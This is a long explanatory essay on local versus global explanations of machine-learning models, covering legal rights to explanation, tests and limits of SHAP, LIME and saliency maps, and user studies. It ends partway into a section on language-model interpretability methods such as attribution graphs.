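Some legal duties concern a decision about one person. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to meaningful information about "the logic involved". Taken alone, that phrase could mean the logic of the model in general.

The Court of Justice of the European Union adopted a more personal reading in February 2025, in the case of the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract (C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria). The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because the person couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which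 is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Someone seriously affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. The right was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties on high-risk systems.

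Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements this duty, describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and reports the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. For a scorecard that adds up points, the difference between the applicant's points on a factor and the average is that factor's Shapley value. The method therefore picks the factors with the most negative Shapley values, though the rule is much older than SHAP.

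This makes SHAP a natural choice for a lender that replaces its scorecard with a black box. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) suggests using Shapley scores to give declined applicants a clear and concise reason. But the match is exact only for additive models. The refused applicant in the toy model would be given "loan size" and "employment" as two equal reasons, without being told that they interact.

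Other legal duties concern the whole system. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that covers the system's general logic and main design choices. Bhatt and colleagues describe how financial organisations in the United States audited every model internally, with tests that drew on SR 11-7, the banking regulators' guidance on model risk at the time. Under this guidance, organisations were expected to evaluate whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it continuously and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The data scientists who described these audits did not yet use explanation tools, but saw them as a way to check a model's soundness on various cases. Financial institutions also wanted to test how much a model's output changed when an input changed slightly. However, a collection of single cases can validate a model only if someone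 has chosen the cases to represent the model's use.

The law is thus a strong reason for local explanations in lending but a weak one elsewhere. Four fifths of the dental studies also used them, which the nature of images explains better than credit rules do. Even in lending, a bank may have to give reasons to a refused applicant and also explain the whole model to its auditors. The credit-risk organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed was planning to average its Shapley values over refused applicants to show risk analysts which features mattered most across all refusals.

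## Are local explanations accurate, and do they help people?

Local explanations are popular and some laws require them, but that doesn't show that they are accurate or that they help people make better decisions. Researchers have checked their accuracy with experiments and proofs, and their usefulness with user studies.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks convincing, but a program that merely traced the outlines of objects would highlight the bird too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to tell the difference:

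1. Replace the weights of a trained network with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The network loses what it learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change too.
2. Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

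Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those maps by the ones from Grad-CAM.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions almost immediately stopped matching those in the original map. The outline probably survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If both the background and the baseline are black, the difference is zero and the background stays blank, whatever the weights are. Someone who looks only at which areas light up could therefore mistake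 an untrained network's map for a real explanation.

These results count against particular methods rather than saliency maps in general. Grad-CAM, which more than half of the dental studies used, passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the first test and found that randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified.

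Researchers still use the test, but sometimes read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that randomising the weights changes the maps greatly, and takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test can't establish that, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed.

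### Methods that disagree

Two methods can both depend on the model and still explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy made refusal more likely and one in which it made refusal less likely.

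The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

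Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because some methods, such as gradients and Shapley values, measure different things. This may partly explain why, on the COMPAS data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The toy model shows the same split. Multiplying the applicant's gradients (−1 and +2) by the feature values (2 and −1) gives −2 for both features, which matches integrated gradients in sign and ranking but has the opposite sign to the plain gradient for employment.

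Users therefore have to know which question each method answers, and few seem to. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in about two thirds of the pairs that included it.

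*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it, and letting developers control how much the methods disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree are not necessarily useful. In the toy model, Shapley values and integrated gradients can agree about the refused applicant, but neither reveals the interaction.

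Even a single method can give different answers if the lender retrains its model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the most important feature by SHAP changed in 68% of 77 public datasets, and the reasons a lender sends to a refused applicant could change purely by chance in training. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect). If one training run produces a model that relies on income and the next produces an equally accurate one that relies on savings, a ranking faithful to each model must change between runs. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two features. SHAP still calculates the values correctly for each model, according to the paper.

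### What attributions can't guarantee

An applicant who reads that income contributed +1 to the score will probably conclude that a higher income would raise it further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, including SHAP and integrated gradients:

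- **Completeness**, the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average.
- **Linearity**: if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.

Two imaginary models with a single feature, income, show how the proof works. All four values of income are equally likely.

| Income | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
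|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score from model B | −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Models A and B both have an average score of 0 and give an applicant with an income of 1 a score of 1. By completeness, income gets an attribution of 1 in both. But raising the income to 2 would raise the score to 2 in model A and lower it to −1 in model B, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether a higher income would raise or lower the score.

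The proof extends this trick to models with many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, it constructs a model with both by adjusting the predictions further away. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes a model class flexible enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models.

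The result is a limit on any rule for reading attributions:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Suppose the question is whether a higher income would lower the score. The rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of answering correctly when a higher income would lower the score, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of answering correctly when it wouldn't. Flipping a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

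A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones, so the theorem doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They picked 20 test cases and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They used these measurements as the correct answers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

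The tabular networks were small, so these experiments are better evidence about the methods than about any particular bank's model. They also test SHAP on questions its definition doesn't address, but this is fair because people use it to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patients' measured survival.

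Their alternative is to query the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, the lender can change the income and run the model again. More general questions need more queries. For a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This check never gives a false positive and detects over 90% of the models whose output can move that much.

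### Can simple models rescue local explanations?

Bilodeau's theorem leaves open whether other kinds of explanation do better, and how simple a model must be for an explanation to help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) addresses both questions. It starts with what the recipient of an explanation already knows about the type of model, such as that it is a decision tree with at most three levels. The prediction rules out every model of this type that would have given a different result. An explanation is **informative** if it also rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction alone left open.

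Suppose a self-employed applicant knows that the score changes in a straight line with loan size. From a score of −2 for a loan of size 2 and a slope of −1, the applicant can work out the score for any other loan size, such as +1 for a loan of size −1. If the score could follow any smooth curve, the same information would not guarantee the score for any other loan size. Even tiny wiggles in a straight line can cause this problem, because the slope at one point might belong to a wiggle.

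| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness | The steepness is limited and the slope can change only slowly |
| Shapley values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
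| Anchor without exceptions | | The model is a decision tree, whatever its depth |
| A counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| The nearest counterfactual | | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because anyone closer to the applicant must get the same outcome. In the toy model, a request for a loan of size −1 is one of the two nearest counterfactuals, so the applicant can deduce that the lender would also have refused a loan of size 1. Most software can't guarantee this, because it searches for a close counterfactual without proving that no closer one exists.

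This result is a problem for the usual argument for local explanations. Organisations use them because their models are too complicated to read, but the standard methods come with a guarantee only if the recipient knows that the model is fairly simple. Günther and colleagues recommend including that information with the explanation, for example as a limit on how quickly the predictions can change.

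The researchers' standard is strict because it counts only what the recipient can deduce with certainty. They leave open what people could conclude with high probability. A doctor or engineer often needs only a good hint, and the researchers accept that local explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging. The standard is also lenient in one way, since an explanation that rules out a single odd pattern counts as informative even if nobody could use it. The results cover only tabular data.

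### Finding a faulty model

The best-known user study of LIME concerns debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 people a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten people trusted it before seeing explanations, and only three did afterwards. The conditions were favourable to LIME, because highlighting patches of an image can show that a classifier relies on snow.

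*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reported a similar result with programs that play the video game Breakout. One program had learned to rely on extra "hint" pixels on the screen instead of the game. When participants watched ordinary videos, 67.7% thought this program was following the ball. When they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, because in some frames the program attended to both the ball and the hint pixels.

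In both experiments, the researchers chose a flawed model and gave participants an explanation that could expose the flaw. Working data scientists have to choose the tool and interpret its output themselves. Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. Krishna and colleagues summarise that study as showing that they didn't understand the techniques well and couldn't use them effectively to debug models. So local explanations can reveal a model's faults, but a team using SHAP may still miss them.

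### Deciding with a model's help

Someone who uses a model to make decisions usually wants to know whether its prediction is right, which is a different question from how the model reached it. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two studies of this situation. In the first, professional fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. Some analysts saw only the model's score, and others also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a method for tree models. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

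The second study used a stand-in for the task of matching papers submitted to scientific conferences with suitable reviewers. Participants compared texts with the help of highlights from standard explanation methods. Most found the highlights helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two texts, without explaining the model, led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or the scores alone.

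One possible reason for these failures is that the explanations contained nothing useful for the task. To test this in fraud detection, the group trained a program to predict which purchases were fraudulent from the information the analysts saw, including the explanations. Chen and Talwalkar report that the results matched those of the user study. This suggests that better training for analysts wouldn't have been enough. An analyst learns little from being told that a score is high because of an unusual delivery address if the address is already on the screen.

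### Challenging a decision

Regulators want people to be able to contest automated decisions, and the largest of these experiments tested whether explanations help them do it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recruited 8,860 UK adults. Each judged five imaginary credit decisions and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were correct, and three were wrongful refusals:

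- The algorithm used wrong data, recording a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- It relied too heavily on one feature, past debt collection, and ignored an income of £180,000.
- It failed to consider a relevant feature, an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The first was an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, including its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and the direction of their effects. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the results for the data overview and, for the other three, the difference from those results in percentage points.

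| | Data overview | Features | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to consider a feature | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The data overview did best on average, although the two explanations that focused on features without giving the rule were slightly better for spotting wrong data. People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident but made worse judgements. The exact rule did the most harm, even though it was the most complete and faithful account of the algorithm's decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of asking whether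 it was sensible. Alternatively, the extra information may have made the errors harder to notice.

These findings agree with those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021). In their experiments, as Belton and colleagues describe them, giving people more information about a model could make it harder for them to notice its mistakes. Those models were supposed to be interpretable, so the problem isn't limited to post-hoc explanations. A bank that replaced its black-box model with a readable scorecard could have the same problem.

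The British experiment has some limits as evidence about real refusals. A decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would miss payments, so participants were partly guessing what the researchers considered relevant. Every group received an explanation, so the data overview was better than the other explanations but not necessarily better than none. None of the explanations was a counterfactual, although counterfactuals are meant partly to help people contest decisions. The experiment also didn't compare explanations of different scope, because feature importance and the applicant's own data appeared side by side.

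### Local against global

Few studies give one group local explanations and another group global ones. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, did so with 160 online workers, who judged whether predictions of rearrest were fair. The model was a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, either in its original, racially biased form or after processing to reduce the bias. Each participant saw six defendants and one of four explanations:

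- **Global**: how strongly each feature influences the model, or what share of the people in each category were rearrested or not.
- **Local**: which changes to this defendant's features would alter the prediction, or what share of defendants with the same features had the predicted outcome.

For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider with local explanations than with global ones. It was significantly wider with the local explanation based on changes than with the global list of influences (p = 0.02). Two other comparisons between local and global styles showed the same pattern but were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for both).

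This is reasonable evidence that local explanations are better for detecting unfair treatment of a particular person. The result isn't surprising, because the most effective explanation was a direct statement that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. Participants given a list of weights have to work that out themselves. Even the direct statement had no such effect on the third of participants who considered the use of race fair or had no objection to it. Global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair, which is a risk if the model is biased.

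Global explanations seem to matter more when people need to understand a system's general strategy. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber and colleagues studied programs that play a video game. Their global explanation was a short video of selected moments in the game, and their local explanation was a saliency map for each moment, showing what the program attended to. The choice of moments strongly affected how well people understood the programs, but the benefit of adding saliency maps was less clear. A saliency map of an unimportant moment doesn't show viewers what the program does when it is in danger.

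The relative value of videos and local explanations depends on what people need to learn about the program's strategy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined similar videos with a different local explanation, which shows how much each of a program's goals influenced a particular move. Both the videos and the local explanations significantly helped participants rank the goals by their importance to the program. An explanation that names the goals behind a move is much more relevant to that task than a map of pixels.

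Combining local and global explanations may work best for helping people suggest improvements to a system, but the evidence is weak. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, tested a program that recommends research papers to computer scientists. The local explanation gave two to four terms that accounted for one recommendation, and the global one listed the 80 terms that mattered most overall. In a first study with 30 researchers, those given both explanations felt better able to explain how the system should change than those given only the global one (p = 0.015) or only the local one (p = 0.030). Neither result remained significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

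A second study with 30 participants found no significant difference in how accurately people spotted irrelevant recommendations or relevant papers that the system would miss. For one of the two topics, people with only the global explanation found a missed paper faster than people with both global and local explanations (p = 0.018, again uncorrected). This is plausibly because the system was recommending only papers about coronavirus misinformation. A list of its top terms made that obvious, whereas a user with local explanations had to compare several recommendations to notice it. But a follow-up with time limits didn't confirm any advantage.

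People's preferences also vary with their experience. Radensky and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists found both local and global explanations useful for understanding a model, but novices preferred local ones and experts preferred global ones. This may help explain why local explanations are popular with customers and support staff. But preference is poor evidence that local explanations work better, since participants in the British credit experiment felt most confident with explanations that made their judgements worse.

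## Can local explanations be added up into a picture of the whole model?

An analyst who can explain one prediction can explain every prediction in a dataset and combine the results. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) questioned this approach, because examining many explanations takes a lot of human effort and it was unclear whether anyone could combine them without contradictions. In the toy loan model, for example, a larger loan raises the score of a salaried applicant and lowers that of a self-employed one. Only some ways of combining the explanations preserve this difference.

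### Averaging Shapley values

The standard global chart in the SHAP software ranks features by their mean absolute Shapley value:

(1/n) Σ |φⱼ|, summed over the n cases

Here φⱼ is the Shapley value of feature j in each case. Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would cancel out.

In the toy model, each feature's Shapley value is half the score. These are the values for loan size:

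| | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Employment has the same values, so both features have the mean of 0.75 calculated earlier. The chart correctly shows that the features matter equally, but it doesn't show that the effect of loan size reverses with employment. As with permutation importance, an additive model without reversal (0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂) would produce the same chart.

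An average also combines the size of an effect with how often it occurs. A feature that changes 1% of predictions by 10 points has the same average effect as one that changes every prediction by 0.1 points. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicted the risk of death from the records of 14,407 people. They found that some medical tests had little importance on average but greatly changed the predictions for a few people. A beeswarm plot shows these individual effects.

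### Charts that keep the individual values

Other charts avoid averaging. They need Shapley values for the whole dataset, so they depend on a fast method such as Tree SHAP. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that, for a dataset of kidney patients, general-purpose sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary Shapley values, and over three years to compute values that separate out interactions.

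A dependence plot has a dot for each case, with the feature's value on one axis and its Shapley value on the other. In the mortality model, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk by different amounts for different people, and colouring the dots by age showed that it raised the predicted risk more when high blood pressure began early. In the toy model, every loan size would have dots both above and below zero, so an analyst would see that something other than loan size determines the direction of the effect. Colouring the dots by employment would reveal two crossing lines.

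SHAP interaction values divide each prediction among single features and pairs of features. For the refused applicant, loan size and employment each contribute 0 on their own, and the pair contributes the full −2. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) extends the calculation to larger combinations, but does not show whether seeing the results helps people understand a model better.

Shapley values can also divide up a model's error instead of its predictions, which helps to monitor a model in use. Lundberg and colleagues simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The fault was not visible in the overall error, but a chart of one room's contribution to the error showed when it began. The same kind of chart also revealed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem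 in the hospital's electronic records.

### How people read the summaries

Analysts rely heavily on the simple bar chart. In 2020, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten experienced users of interpretability tools for *Summarize with Caution*. The interviews covered their work in general, but all ten mentioned using rankings by mean absolute value. Participants knew that these rankings could be misleading.

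The researchers compared this ranking with three others:

- **Range**: the difference between a feature's highest and lowest Shapley values, which picks out features with an extreme effect on at least a few cases.
- **Typical range**: the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which excludes outliers.
- **Frequency in the top three**: the share of cases in which the feature is one of the three most important.

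The feature rankings differed noticeably for a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss came eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain came third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute value (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gain) but were in the top three for 34% of people.

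In a second study, seven of the ten users each examined a model with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings. Both times, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and how they would start debugging it. With the usual ranking alone, most concentrated on a few features, typically three to five. With all four, they became less certain of their answers, and five of the seven discussed investigating features whose rank varied. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant the values were missing or mistyped. Participants worried that comparing several rankings would take too long in everyday work.

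Participants had access to the detail in beeswarm and dependence plots throughout, but Okeson and colleagues conclude that it wasn't prominent enough to prevent overconfidence. Everyone saw the single ranking first, though, so some of the change may have come from spending more time with the model. The study also didn't measure whether people's answers became more accurate as their confidence fell.

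The extra rankings wouldn't help with the toy model. Each feature has a range of 2 and a typical range of 2, and both are in the top three for every applicant. Any summary that treats features separately will miss the interaction.

### Showing a few well-chosen cases

Another option is to show people a small selection of the local explanations. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, chooses them as follows:

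1. Explain every case with LIME.
2. Measure each feature's overall importance by adding up its absolute weights across the cases and taking the square root.
3. Pick the case whose explanation covers the most important features, then keep adding the case that contributes the most importance from features not yet covered.
4. Stop at the number of explanations a person is willing to read.

This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

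Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with the newsgroup classifier described earlier and a version trained on cleaned data. The original was more accurate on the test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants without expertise in machine learning saw explanations of predictions for up to six texts and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did considerably better with texts picked by SP-LIME than with texts picked at random. The task suited the method, because people can easily see that a word from a message header has nothing to do with religion.

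SP-LIME selects explanations that cover different features, but it does not account for differences in how a feature affects the prediction. In the toy model, every explanation involves both features, so the first applicant it picks already achieves full coverage. The selection rule then gives no preference to showing a salaried applicant alongside a self-employed one.

*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) avoids this problem by treating each local explanation as a small model that can make predictions for other cases. It selects a few of these models so that as many cases as possible have at least one that predicts them well. In the toy model, the linear approximation around the refused applicant is −x₁ + 2x₂ + 2, which gives the exact score, −x₁, for every self-employed applicant. The approximation around any salaried applicant is exact for all salaried applicants. Two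 of the eight explanations, one from each group, are therefore enough to reproduce every score.

In experiments on 12 datasets, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that five explanations often matched the black box about as closely as 500 did. However, a new case needs a rule for choosing which explanation applies, and they use the one assigned to the most similar training case. On census data, a single linear model for everyone was closer to the black box on average for new cases than the full set of local models. But the single model was within the chosen margin of error for only about 60% of cases, which left many people without an accurate explanation.

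### Clustering heat maps

Averaging doesn't work for heat maps, because the same pixel shows different things in different images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, group similar heat maps instead. Their method, **spectral relevance analysis**, has four steps:

1. Produce a heat map for every image in a class. The researchers use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the model and divides its score among the pixels.
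2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them by similarity.
4. Use a statistic from the clustering to find clearly separated groups, and have a person inspect them.

The researchers applied the method to an older type of image classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier had four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used a tag naming the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse images. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

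Individual heat maps had already revealed the tag in the horse images, but clustering also found something the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added at the borders to make images square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

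Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, provide current tools for this analysis and use them to reproduce the horse result. They recommend looking for small outlying clusters, since these may come from a shortcut that works for only some of the images. A person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common and whether the model should be using it.

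Lundberg and colleagues similarly cluster patients by their Shapley values, to find groups with a similar risk for similar reasons. This method would not find the important groups in the toy model. Both Shapley values are half the score, so two clusters would separate approvals from refusals, and each would contain both salaried and self-employed applicants.

### Merging rules and forming groups

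A local explanation can be a rule that combines features. For the refused applicant, the rule might be "if self-employed and the loan is above average, refuse". If we write one such rule for each of the eight kinds of applicant and remove the duplicates, four rules remain, and together they reproduce every decision.

Real rules often overlap or conflict. GLocalX (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021), the rule-merging method mentioned earlier, starts with the sets of rules that cover the most similar cases. When overlapping rules agree on the outcome, it widens their conditions. For example, it merges "refuse office clerks aged 50 or over" and "refuse anyone aged 40 or over" into the second rule. When two rules conflict, it narrows the less accurate one. It keeps each merger only if the merger doesn't worsen the balance between simplicity and agreement with the black box.

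Merging local explanations depends on similar cases having similar explanations. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) warns that this may not be true when a program generates each explanation separately.

For a random forest trained on COMPAS data, GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, which matched the forest's predictions in 86% of cases. But one of the published rules predicts no rearrest for men under 45 with at least four prior offences, even though the paper reports that defendants covered by the rules that predict rearrest had 9.89 prior offences on average, against 2.75 for the others. The outcomes in the published rules may have been switched by mistake. The example is therefore good evidence that GLocalX can shorten a set of rules, but weaker evidence that people can learn from the shorter set.

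An analyst can also divide the cases into groups and explain each group. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CohEx* that averaging local explanations within a group isn't enough, because the model's behaviour outside the group can influence those explanations. Among self-employed applicants in the toy model, the mean absolute Shapley values are still 0.75 for both features, since SHAP compares these applicants with salaried ones too.

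CohEx recalculates the explanations using only cases from the same group. If SHAP compares self-employed applicants only with one another, employment gets a value of 0 because it never varies, and loan size gets −x₁. The refused applicant's loan size now accounts for the entire −2. Among salaried applicants, loan size gets x₁. Comparing the two groups shows that the effect of loan size reverses with employment, although employment appears not to matter in the explanation for either group alone.

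This works because we already know how to split the applicants. CohEx searches for groups by repeatedly clustering the cases and recalculating their explanations, favouring groups whose members have similar explanations. With Shapley values, it would not favour the split by employment. The average squared distance between each applicant's values and the group average rises from 1.25 with everyone in one group to 2.5 after the split, because loan size then gets larger values that vary with the amount requested.

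Meng and colleagues also mention VINE, which clusters the lines that show how each case's prediction changes as one feature varies. In the toy model, the lines for loan size form the X described earlier, so clustering them would separate salaried from self-employed applicants.

### Is the difference between local and global one of degree?

Meng and colleagues describe local and global explanations as the two ends of a spectrum. A single group containing all cases gives a global explanation, and a separate group for each case gives local ones. *Explainable AI needs formalization* distinguishes the two more sharply for feature attributions, which are global if they depend only on the model and local if they also depend on the input.

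The mean absolute Shapley value doesn't fit that definition of global, because it depends on whose predictions the analyst averages. If the toy lender's applicants asked only for loans of size −1 or 1, the mean for each feature would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the model would be the same. The spectrum better describes how many cases an explanation covers.

However, an aggregate can cover every case without showing how the model behaves. The bar chart and the two linear approximations both cover all eight kinds of applicant, but a reader can work out a score only from the approximations, and only by knowing which one applies to whom. An aggregate shows how a model behaves if it keeps the conditions under which each local explanation holds. Reducing each feature to one number shows which features matter but not how the model uses them.

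Aggregation also can't correct a method's consistent errors. Averaging over similar cases can reduce random noise, as Meng and colleagues note, but if a method gives savings half the credit for the effect of income, the average will too. And if the model has a fault that affects only a type of applicant missing from the dataset, combining the explanations won't reveal it.

The combined explanation also cannot replace the explanations of single decisions. Setzu and colleagues reject a strict division between local and global methods but acknowledge that a merged rule can explain a particular decision less accurately than the original local rule.

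## Does the argument hold for large language models?

A large language model continues a text one **token** (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score, called a **logit**, for every token it could write next, and normally picks one with a high score. A chatbot's answer is therefore a series of predictions, often hundreds, each of which depends on the text before it. The input can be any text, so an analyst can't try every value, as they can with loan sizes when calculating partial dependence. This seems to strengthen the case for explaining single outputs, but developers also have to judge whether a model is safe to release, which depends on how it would respond to every input it might receive.

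The main methods for language models fall into the same categories as those for other models:

| Method | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph: a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the next token | Post-hoc | One prediction |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring features inside the model | Post-hoc | Part of the model |
| Chain of thought: reasoning that the model writes before its answer | In-situ | One answer |
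| Concept module: a layer of named concepts just before the output | In-situ, by a design chosen before training | One prediction |
| Weight-sparse training, which leaves few connections to read | Ad-hoc | Parts, and groups of similar prompts |

### Tracing one answer to one prompt

Most language models are **transformers**, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The numbers the neurons produce for a particular text are their **activations**. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. One suspected cause is **superposition**, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

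Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, present a way around this problem, developed at the AI company Anthropic. They build an **attribution graph** as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the blocks of neurons. Its units, called features, should reproduce the blocks' outputs while only a few of them are active at once. The largest substitute for the model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.
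2. Label each feature by reading texts that activate it.
3. Run the original model on one prompt and keep its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, add an error term to make up the difference.
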